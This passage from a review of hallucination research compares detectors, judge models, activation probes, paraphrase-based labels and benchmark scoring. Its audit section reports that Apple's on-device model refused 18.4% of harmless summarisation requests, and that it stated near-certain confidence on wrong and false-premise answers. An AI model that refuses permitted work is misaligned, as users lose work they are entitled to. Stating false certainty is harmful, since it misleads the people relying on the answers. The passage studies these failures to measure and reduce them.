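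P(True)'s AUROC of 0.331 is worse than guessing, so the score was informative but in the wrong direction. The good outputs in this test were admissions of doubt, and GPT-4o evidently tended to assign them a lower probability of being true than its inventions. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.669, but a user would first have to know that the question had no answer. Of the other twelve detectors below 0.5, only three were below it by more than the margin of error.

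The grading may overcount fabrications. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer" and counted every response without one as a fabrication. "Scientists still disagree about this" would have counted as a fabrication, although it makes no false claim. Such grading errors also tend to push AUROC towards 0.5.

The division into cells is weaker still. The Entrenched cell contained 62.0% of all responses from Llama-3-8B, 71.8% from GPT-4o and 71.2% from Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the selected consistency check was exact match, which compares wording literally and gave every response a score of 0. Identical scores can't separate consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but the sorting rule counted them all as consistent. Chauhan therefore calls the Knotted share of about 29% an artefact. The same reasoning applies to the Entrenched share of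 about 71%, which shows only that those responses had high token confidence.

The figure for Llama-3-8B does rest on both measurements, and another 27.0% of its responses fell in Drift. But its probability score had an AUROC of 0.502 on these questions, so the threshold worked barely better than chance. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the detectors failed on unanswerable questions than that the models repeated themselves.

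Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and argues that every detector based on outputs must fail when a model confidently repeats an invention about something nobody knows. This is true of consistency checks and token probabilities, but a judge could recognize that nobody can know the best-selling song of 2090. The judges failed in the experiments, though a newer judge or different instructions might change that result. Chauhan recommends screening out such questions before scoring, so that the system can refuse them or search for a source.

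### Another model as judge

For questions that do have answers, a judge is the obvious remedy for Entrenched errors. On trivia, the four judges had these AUROCs:

| Model that answered | Judge: Llama-3-8B | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o | 0.589 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.651 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.568 | 0.572 | 0.538 | 0.627 |

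Each model judged its own answers less well than the other models did, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. This would happen if a model made the same mistakes when judging as when answering. The other judges also knew more trivia than Llama-3-8B, so its row doesn't isolate the benefit of an independent judge. But knowledge isn't the only factor, since on PopQA Llama-3-8B judged GPT-4o's answers at least as well as Claude did, with an AUROC of 0.744 against 0.714.

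The judges did much worse on the two stronger models. GPT-4o answered 80% of the trivia questions correctly, and its remaining errors may be ones that other models also make. Some may not be real errors, because the grading program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals, articles and punctuation. A correct answer that was worded differently counted as wrong. When a model makes few real errors, these grading mistakes make up a larger share of the errors counted.

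Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same one. This is encouraging for using one model to judge another's answers, but it comes from a single pair of models. A judge that wouldn't make the same mistake may also not know the correct answer, and so may still accept the wrong one.

### Reading the activations

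A repeated error can look the same as a correct answer in a model's outputs but differ from it in the model's activations. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60 on the four models compared. Classifiers trained on those models' activations reached 0.80 to 0.94.

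A very simple classifier worked about as well. It reduces the activations to a few dimensions, averages them separately for correct and incorrect answers, and checks which average a new answer is closer to. Shifting Qwen2-7B's activations towards the "correct" side during generation lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 61%, so the direction the classifier found has some influence on what the model writes.

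The advantage over output-based scores appeared only on misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as the comparison of averages. Cho and colleagues also had the models read prepared answers instead of writing their own. Their results show that activations contain information about correctness, but not how well a detector would work on text the models write themselves.

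A classifier trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of just 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the models trained to follow instructions.

This may explain part of what Chauhan found with a classifier trained on Llama-3-8B's trivia answers. On further trivia it reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the layer of the network. On the unanswerable questions it performed as follows:

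| Layer (of 32) | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.57 |
| 24 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.33–0.52 |

After a correction for testing four layers, only the layer 8 result is still distinguishable from guessing, and only barely, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Llama-3-8B gave 36 responses that counted as correct. A classifier trained on half of the unanswerable questions had 18 of those responses to learn from, and it did no better than chance. With so few examples, its failure doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

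Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer into a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's activations, rather than asking that model to judge the answer. The final score is (1 − λ) times the first classifier's score plus λ times the second's, with the weight λ chosen on separate data. Across the four models and two question sets, AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

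In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's own activations gave a score of 0.825. Llama 3.1 70B's activations alone gave 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Someone without access to Qwen's activations would therefore have lost very little here, though they would still need an open second model and labelled answers for training.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Some confident errors are not due to missing knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for them in seven open models with a three-step test:

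1. The model answers the plain question correctly every time, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5.
2. It answers the same question wrongly after a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain answers to minimise the number of certain errors plus uncertain correct answers, in samples with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. This is equivalent to maximising Youden's J.

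Between 10% and 40% of the errors that passed the first two steps also exceeded the threshold. Instruction tuning seemed to worsen the problem. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

To check that these errors weren't random, Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introduction, about two students taking an exam. They then divided the number of high-certainty errors that occurred in both tests by the number that occurred in either. When they measured certainty by first-token probability, this overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for randomly chosen errors.

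The 10% to 40% is probably somewhat too high, because some of the answers counted as errors were correct. For a question about the measure of the number of species in an area, the reference answer was "biodiversity", so "species richness", the standard term, counted as an error. Molly Parker counted as a wrong answer to who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, even though she played the role in the 2018 remake. Other examples are real errors. Mistral's instruction-trained model correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, but after the child's introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

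Checking for low certainty can't reveal these errors, and some have a semantic entropy near zero, so sampling the same prompt again wouldn't help either. Asking the plain question would, because the model then gives the correct answer. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge as well as by its certainty. An Entrenched error in *DECK* could occur with or without that knowledge. A model that lacks the fact needs an outside source, but a different prompt may be enough for one that has it.

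### False claims that build on earlier ones

*DECK* covers only short answers to single questions, and its three models date from 2024 and 2025. A long answer can contain errors from several cells. Chauhan suggests measuring consistency and confidence separately for each claim, but hasn't tested this.

In a long answer, one false claim can also lead to others. A model that has named the wrong engineer for a bridge may then describe that engineer's training and other bridges. *Reliability Scales Inversely* examined such runs of false claims in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first claims.

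This suggests that a detector which compares a model only with itself works better on the first error than on later ones. But the comparison covers only false claims, so it gives no AUROC. Entropy might also fall from one true claim to the next, because the earlier text narrows what can follow.

The paper proposes an explanation involving a second, stronger model. For each possible next token *x*, let δ(*x*) = ln *p*(*x*) − ln *q*(*x*), where *p* is the first model's probability and *q* is the stronger model's. The average of δ² over the first model's distribution equals the square of the average of δ plus the variance of δ. After a false claim, the first model's uncertainty returned to normal within about a token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. A detector that uses only *p* can't compute this disagreement.

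In an experiment on six models, the program changed the next-token probabilities at points of strong disagreement, reducing the variance of δ without changing its average. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This required running the stronger model alongside the first one throughout.

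## Asking the question in other words

A model can repeat a fabrication each time it gets the same prompt, but stop when someone rewords the question. Kim and colleagues built a test on this, which they call re-elicitation. They take a question that a model got wrong, ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, and check whether the correct answer ever appears. If it does, they conclude that the model had access to the fact, so a change of prompt may be enough to fix the error. If it never does, the model probably needs outside information or further training.

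### The rules for labelling an error

The paraphrases have to mean the same as the original question and may not contain hints. Each response counts as correct, as expressed uncertainty, or as a wrong answer given without doubt. The question then gets one of four labels:

- *No hallucination*: the model answers the original prompt correctly.
- *Semantic illusion*: the first response isn't correct, but at least one other phrasing, instruction or decoding setting produces the correct answer.
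- *Expressed uncertainty*: no condition produces the correct answer, and the model voices doubt in at least one.
- *Confabulation*: no condition produces the correct answer, and the model never voices doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

For a worked example, take the invented railway bridge again and let its real designer be Clara Voss. The original prompt is "Who designed the railway bridge?", and the ten paraphrases include "Which engineer drew up the plans for the railway bridge?" The label depends on the answers as follows:

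| Original prompt | Ten paraphrases | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Marsh ten times | confabulation |
| Marsh | ten different wrong names | confabulation |
| Marsh | Marsh nine times, "I don't know" once | expressed uncertainty |
| Marsh | Marsh nine times, Voss once | semantic illusion |
| Marsh | Marsh eight times, "I don't know" once, Voss once | semantic illusion |
| "I don't know" | Marsh nine times, Voss once | semantic illusion |
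| Voss | Marsh ten times | no hallucination |

The labels describe a question rather than the answer that a user saw, and a single correct answer, "Voss", outweighs any number of wrong answers and expressions of doubt. If the model first says "I don't know" and then answers "Voss" to a paraphrase, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination, although the first response made no false claim. That conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own definition of hallucination as confident error.

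In the full test, Kim and colleagues used 450 combinations of 30 paraphrases, three instructions such as "Return a concise answer only", and five decoding settings. Adding conditions can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because any correct answer already found still counts. They therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

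### Most papers count doubt as error

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% use the word for any factual error, 35% only for confident or plausible errors, 21% for text unfaithful to a source, and 4% for text that contradicts itself.

They also surveyed 24 first authors, who answered before seeing the new labels. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. The respondents were volunteers, so the field as a whole may agree less. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) independently makes the same criticism of standard evaluations, which check accuracy but don't separate confident errors from errors expressed with appropriate doubt.

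The audit also looked at remedies in 31 of the papers. Slightly under half concluded that fixing the errors requires, at least in part, outside information or retraining. About three quarters of that group had not tested whether the errors persist when the prompt is changed.

### How many paraphrases are enough

Each paraphrase requires another run, so Kim and colleagues looked for the smallest number that gives stable labels. They drew smaller sets from the pool of 30 paraphrases and compared the resulting labels with those from the whole pool. With about ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, reached about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This shows that ten paraphrases do nearly as well as 30, but the comparison can't show whether 30 are enough, because agreement must reach 1 once the set includes the whole pool.

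Ten paraphrases will miss some correct answers, because correct answers are rare even among semantic illusions. At the median, the correct answer came up on 17% of paraphrases for Gemma 3 12B (about five in thirty) and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B (about four in thirty). If four of thirty paraphrases produce the correct answer, a random ten will miss all four about 18% of the time.

The decoding settings mattered less. Llama gave identical text across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. For routine use, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

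A paraphrase might also hint at the correct answer. To check this, researchers measured how much each paraphrase changed the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the original question. The changes centred on zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases gave no systematic help. Individual paraphrases may still have helped, and one helpful paraphrase is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion.

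### Letting the model say "I don't know"

The three instructions ask only for a short answer. A second version of the test adds a fourth, which includes the sentence "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With ten paraphrases, the questions that the models first got wrong divided up like this:

| Label | Without the fourth instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
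| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

One added sentence seems to remove almost nine tenths of the confabulations because a confabulation is reclassified as expressed uncertainty if the model says "I don't know" in even one condition. The answer to the original prompt is still the same confident error. The shares also exclude questions that the models first got right, so they don't show how many correct answers the added sentence would turn into "I don't know".

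The result shows that a model which states a wrong answer flatly will often express doubt if the prompt allows it. An operator could put the sentence in the system prompt, after checking how much it reduces the number of correct answers.

Kim and colleagues asked for a best guess with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They counted only a refusal or a score of 0% as expressed uncertainty, so even a guess with a score of 10% counts as confident. This strict criterion should affect few questions, because most wrong answers came with high scores.

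### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues then applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to the labelled questions. The methods received the original questions but not the paraphrases or labels. Across all 14, they detected confabulations 6% less often than semantic illusions when the labels did not include the "I don't know" instruction, and the gap was wider when the labels did.

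Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, while those that intervene during or after generation corrected almost none. Even the methods with outside information did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added information often didn't include the missing fact.

Seven of the 14 methods estimate uncertainty in some way. These are their averages, first for labels without the "I don't know" instruction and then for labels with it:

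| Seven uncertainty-based methods | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (0 to 1), without | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination score (0 to 1), with | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, without | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, without | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

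The methods corrected about 4% of confabulations and 30% of semantic illusions, a large gap compared with the standard deviation across methods of 7 or 8 percentage points. Some of the gap follows from the labels, though. Rewording the question would by itself correct a typical semantic illusion 13% to 17% of the time, but it would never correct a confabulation. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw none of the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. But any method that changes the answer is more likely to succeed on a question that the model sometimes gets right.

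The difference in detection is less certain. The 50.4% figure has a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points across the seven methods and covers only the 4% of wrong questions that remained confabulations. Without the "I don't know" instruction, the methods missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions.

The seven methods gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. They conclude that existing detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty.

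This conclusion needs a qualification, because the detectors saw only the original prompt. With the fourth instruction, the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 0.02 to 0.32. Semantic illusions can't lose their label, so more than nine in ten of the questions in that larger share had been confabulations before. The model had therefore answered their original prompts without voicing doubt. In these cases the detectors flagged a confident error on a question where the model would express doubt if invited to, and a user would want to be warned about such errors. Only the figures without the fourth instruction concern doubt that the model voiced uninvited, and they cover just 2% of the wrong questions.

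Performance also depended on the kind of signal a method used. Methods that rely on uncertainty stated in words were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that use internal activations detected confabulations best, which fits the success of activation classifiers on repeated errors. Methods that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group.

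### Lucky guesses

A correct answer among many attempts doesn't prove that the model knew it. Suppose a model has no idea and each answer has a probability *p* of being right by luck. The chance of at least one correct answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Chance of a lucky answer | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 450 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | over 99.9% |
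| 1% | 10% | 26% | 99% |

These values assume independent guesses. A model's answers to similar prompts tend to agree, so the real risk is lower, but it still grows with every condition. A more thorough test therefore counts more lucky guesses as knowledge. These guesses also lower the share of confabulations, so that share isn't a safe upper bound on what the model can't access. The median success rates of 13% and 17% are about what a model would achieve by picking at random among six to eight plausible answers.

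Some tests count a question as solved if any of 16 sampled attempts is correct. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that such a success shows the model can produce the right answer, but not that it can choose it. Similarly, if nine paraphrases give "Marsh" and one gives "Voss", a majority vote returns Marsh even if Voss is correct.

They also found a way to separate guessing from recognition. In their basic experiment, they gave the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. But the token is also a clue, since someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it.

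Sok and colleagues therefore also tried a wrong first token for each question. They took it from a question with the same type of answer, and the model gave it about the same probability as the correct token. A model that used the token only as a clue should continue both with equal confidence. Instead, the four models tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The test used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. Guessing alone can't explain this preference, but the preference is too small to rule out many lucky guesses.

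Stricter criteria for knowledge avoid most of this problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse. For example, one question could be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reversed one "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The model answered each question eight times, and they counted the fact as known only if more than half the gradable answers to every question were correct. A model guessing independently among four options would pass any one of these questions only about 3% of the time.

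*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) had already separated errors that come from missing knowledge from those that occur despite it. *HACK* sorts questions into these two groups by whether the model is consistently wrong or consistently right when asked directly, and leaves out those in between. It then checks the division by altering the model's activations, which corrected up to 22% of the errors where the model had the knowledge and less than 8% of the others. The re-elicitation test has no such check, and its semantic illusions include many of the in-between questions.

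### When no wording works

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may have stored a fact that it doesn't recall in response to any of the paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues gave models the part of a Wikipedia article leading up to a fact, about 100 words on average, and had them complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. But when they didn't reason first, they failed the four-question test on 25% to 33% of the facts.

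The re-elicitation test doesn't allow a passage like this, because it adds context. The test also instructs the model to give only a short answer, which leaves no room for written reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Some confabulations might therefore be reclassified as semantic illusions if the model could reason first.

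Other facts a model knows are harder to elicit. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They chose relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared, and no practical number of samples would have revealed it, but a classifier trained on the model's activations ranked it above every wrong answer.

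Kim and colleagues allow for such cases by describing the knowledge behind a confabulation as absent or inaccessible. The label means that the kind of prompt change tested didn't help. Retraining or a search tool may still be unnecessary, because reasoning or a method that works on activations might be enough.

### Two meanings of confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues count the sotorasib error as a confabulation because the answer changes between runs. Kim and colleagues call it a semantic illusion if the wrong mutation comes first, because another run can give the right one. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

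One paper reports that comparing answers detects confabulations well, and the other reports that confabulations are a blind spot. The two therefore don't contradict each other. Li and Du mix the two meanings, describing confabulation as answers that lack supporting knowledge and contradict one another across runs. A reader who took that as the general meaning would expect answers to disagree whenever knowledge is missing, and would overlook any fabrication that is repeated across runs.

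Farquhar and colleagues' definition suits a detector that runs while people use a model. The detector can measure how much the answers vary without knowing the correct one, then warn the user or withhold the answer. Kim and colleagues' labels require the correct answer to every question, so they can't be used this way. They suit a developer who has a set of known errors and wants to find out which ones a different prompt might fix before paying for a search tool or retraining. The labels also add information that DECK's cells lack, because rewording the question may or may not remove a consistent, confident error.

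Rewording a question can still help when nobody knows the correct answer. If a model's answers to several paraphrases disagree, at least one is wrong, even if the model answers each paraphrase the same way every time. This could expose some of the errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked with a harmless introduction. The disagreement doesn't show which answer is correct, and the method misses any error that the model repeats for every paraphrase.

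## A deployed model that is always sure

Someone who reads a single answer on a phone can't compare ten samples or inspect activations. They may have only the model's stated confidence, a number it writes next to its answer when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number like any other text, so it isn't guaranteed to be well calibrated. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), an August 2026 audit of the language model that Apple builds into its devices, tests how reliable this number is.

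### What the auditors could see

The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the device. App developers can call it through a public interface, FoundationModels. Pandey and colleagues used only this interface and an ordinary laptop. They got text but no token probabilities or activations. The audit doesn't contradict Apple's published results, because those describe a version with a task-specific add-on that outside developers can't use.

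For comparison, the auditors put the same questions to three open models of similar size, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B, which ran on servers. A program with fixed rules graded all the answers. It counted a factual answer as correct if it matched the reference answer, ignoring minor differences in form, and counted any answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100 as confident. The auditors didn't record which version of the operating system they used, and an update may have changed the deployed model since.

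### A number that carries no information

On factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8. The AUROC of that confidence for separating right from wrong answers was 0.471, so a correct answer was slightly less likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. Of the factual answers, 67.9% were wrong and confident.

The strict matching rule probably inflates that share a little, and the share also depends on how hard the questions were. The Apple model was confidently wrong most often, though Gemma came close at 66.0%, followed by Ministral at 54.3% and Llama at 35.7%. Stated confidence was no more useful for these three models than for the Apple model, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

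Pandey and colleagues also tested whether a reader could spot the errors some other way. They took 3,019 confident short answers, 858 of them correct, and measured 15 features that a user can see, such as length, readability and hedging words. Two classifiers trained on these features reached AUROCs of 0.548 and 0.566. They call these scores equivalent to chance, meaning below 0.60, the minimum they think a useful filter would need. The weaker classifier's 95% interval runs from 0.525 to 0.571, so there is a signal, but it is too faint to help anyone decide which answers to check. They also write that the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than any other model's, although their own figure for Gemma, 0.542, is lower.

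### Bins, calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, one sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions and only ever states 60%, 80% or 90%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
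| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* the total, *acc_b* the share correct and *conf_b* the average confidence. Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13 points on a scale of 100.

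The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all answers, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The invented model scores 0.221.

Discrimination is a different property, namely whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures it, and depends only on the order of the confidence values. The next table keeps the same 100 answers, 68 of them correct, and changes only the numbers the model states:

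| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80% or 90%, as above | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.221 |
| 50%, 60% or 80% for the same three groups | 0 | 0.65 | 0.202 |
| 68% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.218 |
| 99% for every answer | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.314 |

Relabelling the three groups fixes the calibration completely but does not change the AUROC. Stating 68% confidence for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, but it does not help anyone choose which answers to check. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same point with a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a reasonable single measure, but it does not show which of the two is poor.

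### Why an error of 70 points is partly mechanical

The Apple model had an ECE of 70.1 points, the worst of the four. When a model states nearly the same confidence every time, almost all its answers fall in one bin, and the ECE is roughly the difference between that confidence and the accuracy. The Apple model's average confidence was 98.8%, which implies that about 29% of its answers were correct. Its ECE therefore mostly reflects its error rate, and harder questions would have raised the ECE even if the model stated its confidence the same way.

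A smaller test in the same audit shows this almost exactly. On 103 trivia questions, the model got 57.3% wrong and had an ECE of 57.2.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the AUROC as the more meaningful result. An app could bring the ECE close to zero on these factual questions by replacing every stated confidence with 29%. The user would then know that most answers are wrong, but not which ones.

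### Questions with a false premise

A false-premise question, such as "Who was the last king of Switzerland?", assumes something untrue. A good response points out that Switzerland has had no kings. A model that supplies a name has fabricated an answer and confirmed the user's mistake.

The audit included 110 such questions. The Apple model declined or challenged the premise on 34 of them and confidently answered the other 76, or 69.1%. Gemma confidently answered 26.4%, Llama 12.7% and Ministral 7.3%. On 150 similar questions that do have answers, the Apple model declined only about 1%, so it wasn't overcautious on those.

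The grading program identified challenges to the premise by searching for listed phrases, so it may have missed some that were worded unusually. Unlike the other models, the Apple model also had to put its output into a fixed format, which might have made it less likely to object. Both effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of 43 to 62 percentage points.

### Refusing harmless requests

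The same model also refused 57 of 310 requests (18.4%) to summarise harmless texts, including emails and news articles. The other three models never refused. Apple offers developers a more permissive setting for transforming text, but switching it on changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts.

A refusal is easy to see because the model openly declines, but showing that it was needless requires showing that the request was harmless. A test set of only harmless requests settles that in advance. Refusing to summarize a text also differs from expressing uncertainty, because a summary needs no knowledge beyond the text supplied.

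The summaries that the Apple model did write were usually faithful to the text. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 86.2% of them as supported by the source, compared with 81.3% for Gemma, 74.3% for Llama and 68.1% for Ministral. Pandey and colleagues describe this as the best result of the four on the Apple model's intended task. A second judge model agreed with 88% of the ratings, but no human checked them.

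The 86.2% apparently leaves out the refusals, since 86.2% of 310 would be 267 summaries and the model wrote only 253. If so, about 218 of the 310 requests, or 70%, ended in a grounded summary. Gemma and Llama refused nothing, so they did better for someone who just wants their emails summarised.

The model answered too readily when questions rested on false premises and refused too readily when asked for summaries. Adjusting its overall caution would not fix both problems, because a change that reduced one would worsen the other.

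### Asking five times

Stated confidence failed on this model, but a consistency check did much better. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and compared several signals on trivia and school maths problems:

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Hedging compared with checking in the written reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
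| Agreement among five answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Many of the model's fabrications changed from run to run, while its stated confidence stayed near 99. A developer can therefore withhold an answer when the five samples disagree too much.

Without the check, the model answered 44 of the 103 trivia questions correctly and 59 incorrectly. With it, the model gave 24 correct and 5 wrong answers and withheld 74, 20 of which were correct. Accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. The ECE fell from 57.2 to 17.2, again almost exactly the percentage of wrong answers among those given, so this improvement came from removing errors rather than from better confidence statements.

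On 76 false-premise questions, confident fabrications fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the check also withheld nearly three quarters of ordinary trivia answers, so it would probably withhold most fabrications even if the system had not learned to recognise false premises.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Developers could train models to admit doubt more often, but most tests don't reward it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam that awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

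Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of expert knowledge, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, so a method that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" can seem to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They argue that adding another specialised hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the others.

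### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. This is more than 0 only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, one sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for *L*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

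For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, a slip that its later version corrects.) At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so answering and abstaining are equally good. The table shows the expected score of an answer on either side of that threshold:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Answer with 60% confidence | Answer with 80% confidence |
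|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for errors, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when an error would do serious harm. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Once the questions stated the penalty, the method scored higher for every model at every penalty tried. When there was no penalty, abstaining had no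 benefit, so the method picked the better of the two answers instead.

Without the two-answer method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question included the penalty, so they would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

### An earlier theorem, and some objections

The incentive to guess explains why fabrications survive later training. Kalai and Vempala had already proposed an explanation of how they arise, in a theorem first circulated in 2023. The theorem covers base models, which have learned only to predict text, and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no one can work out from a rule.

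Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday facts in new text from the same source will then be ones the model has never seen. A model whose output matches the statistics of that source must produce unseen birthdays about that often. It has no way of knowing the right date, and each person has 364 wrong ones, so nearly all these statements will be false. The theorem makes this precise:

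hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small correction terms.

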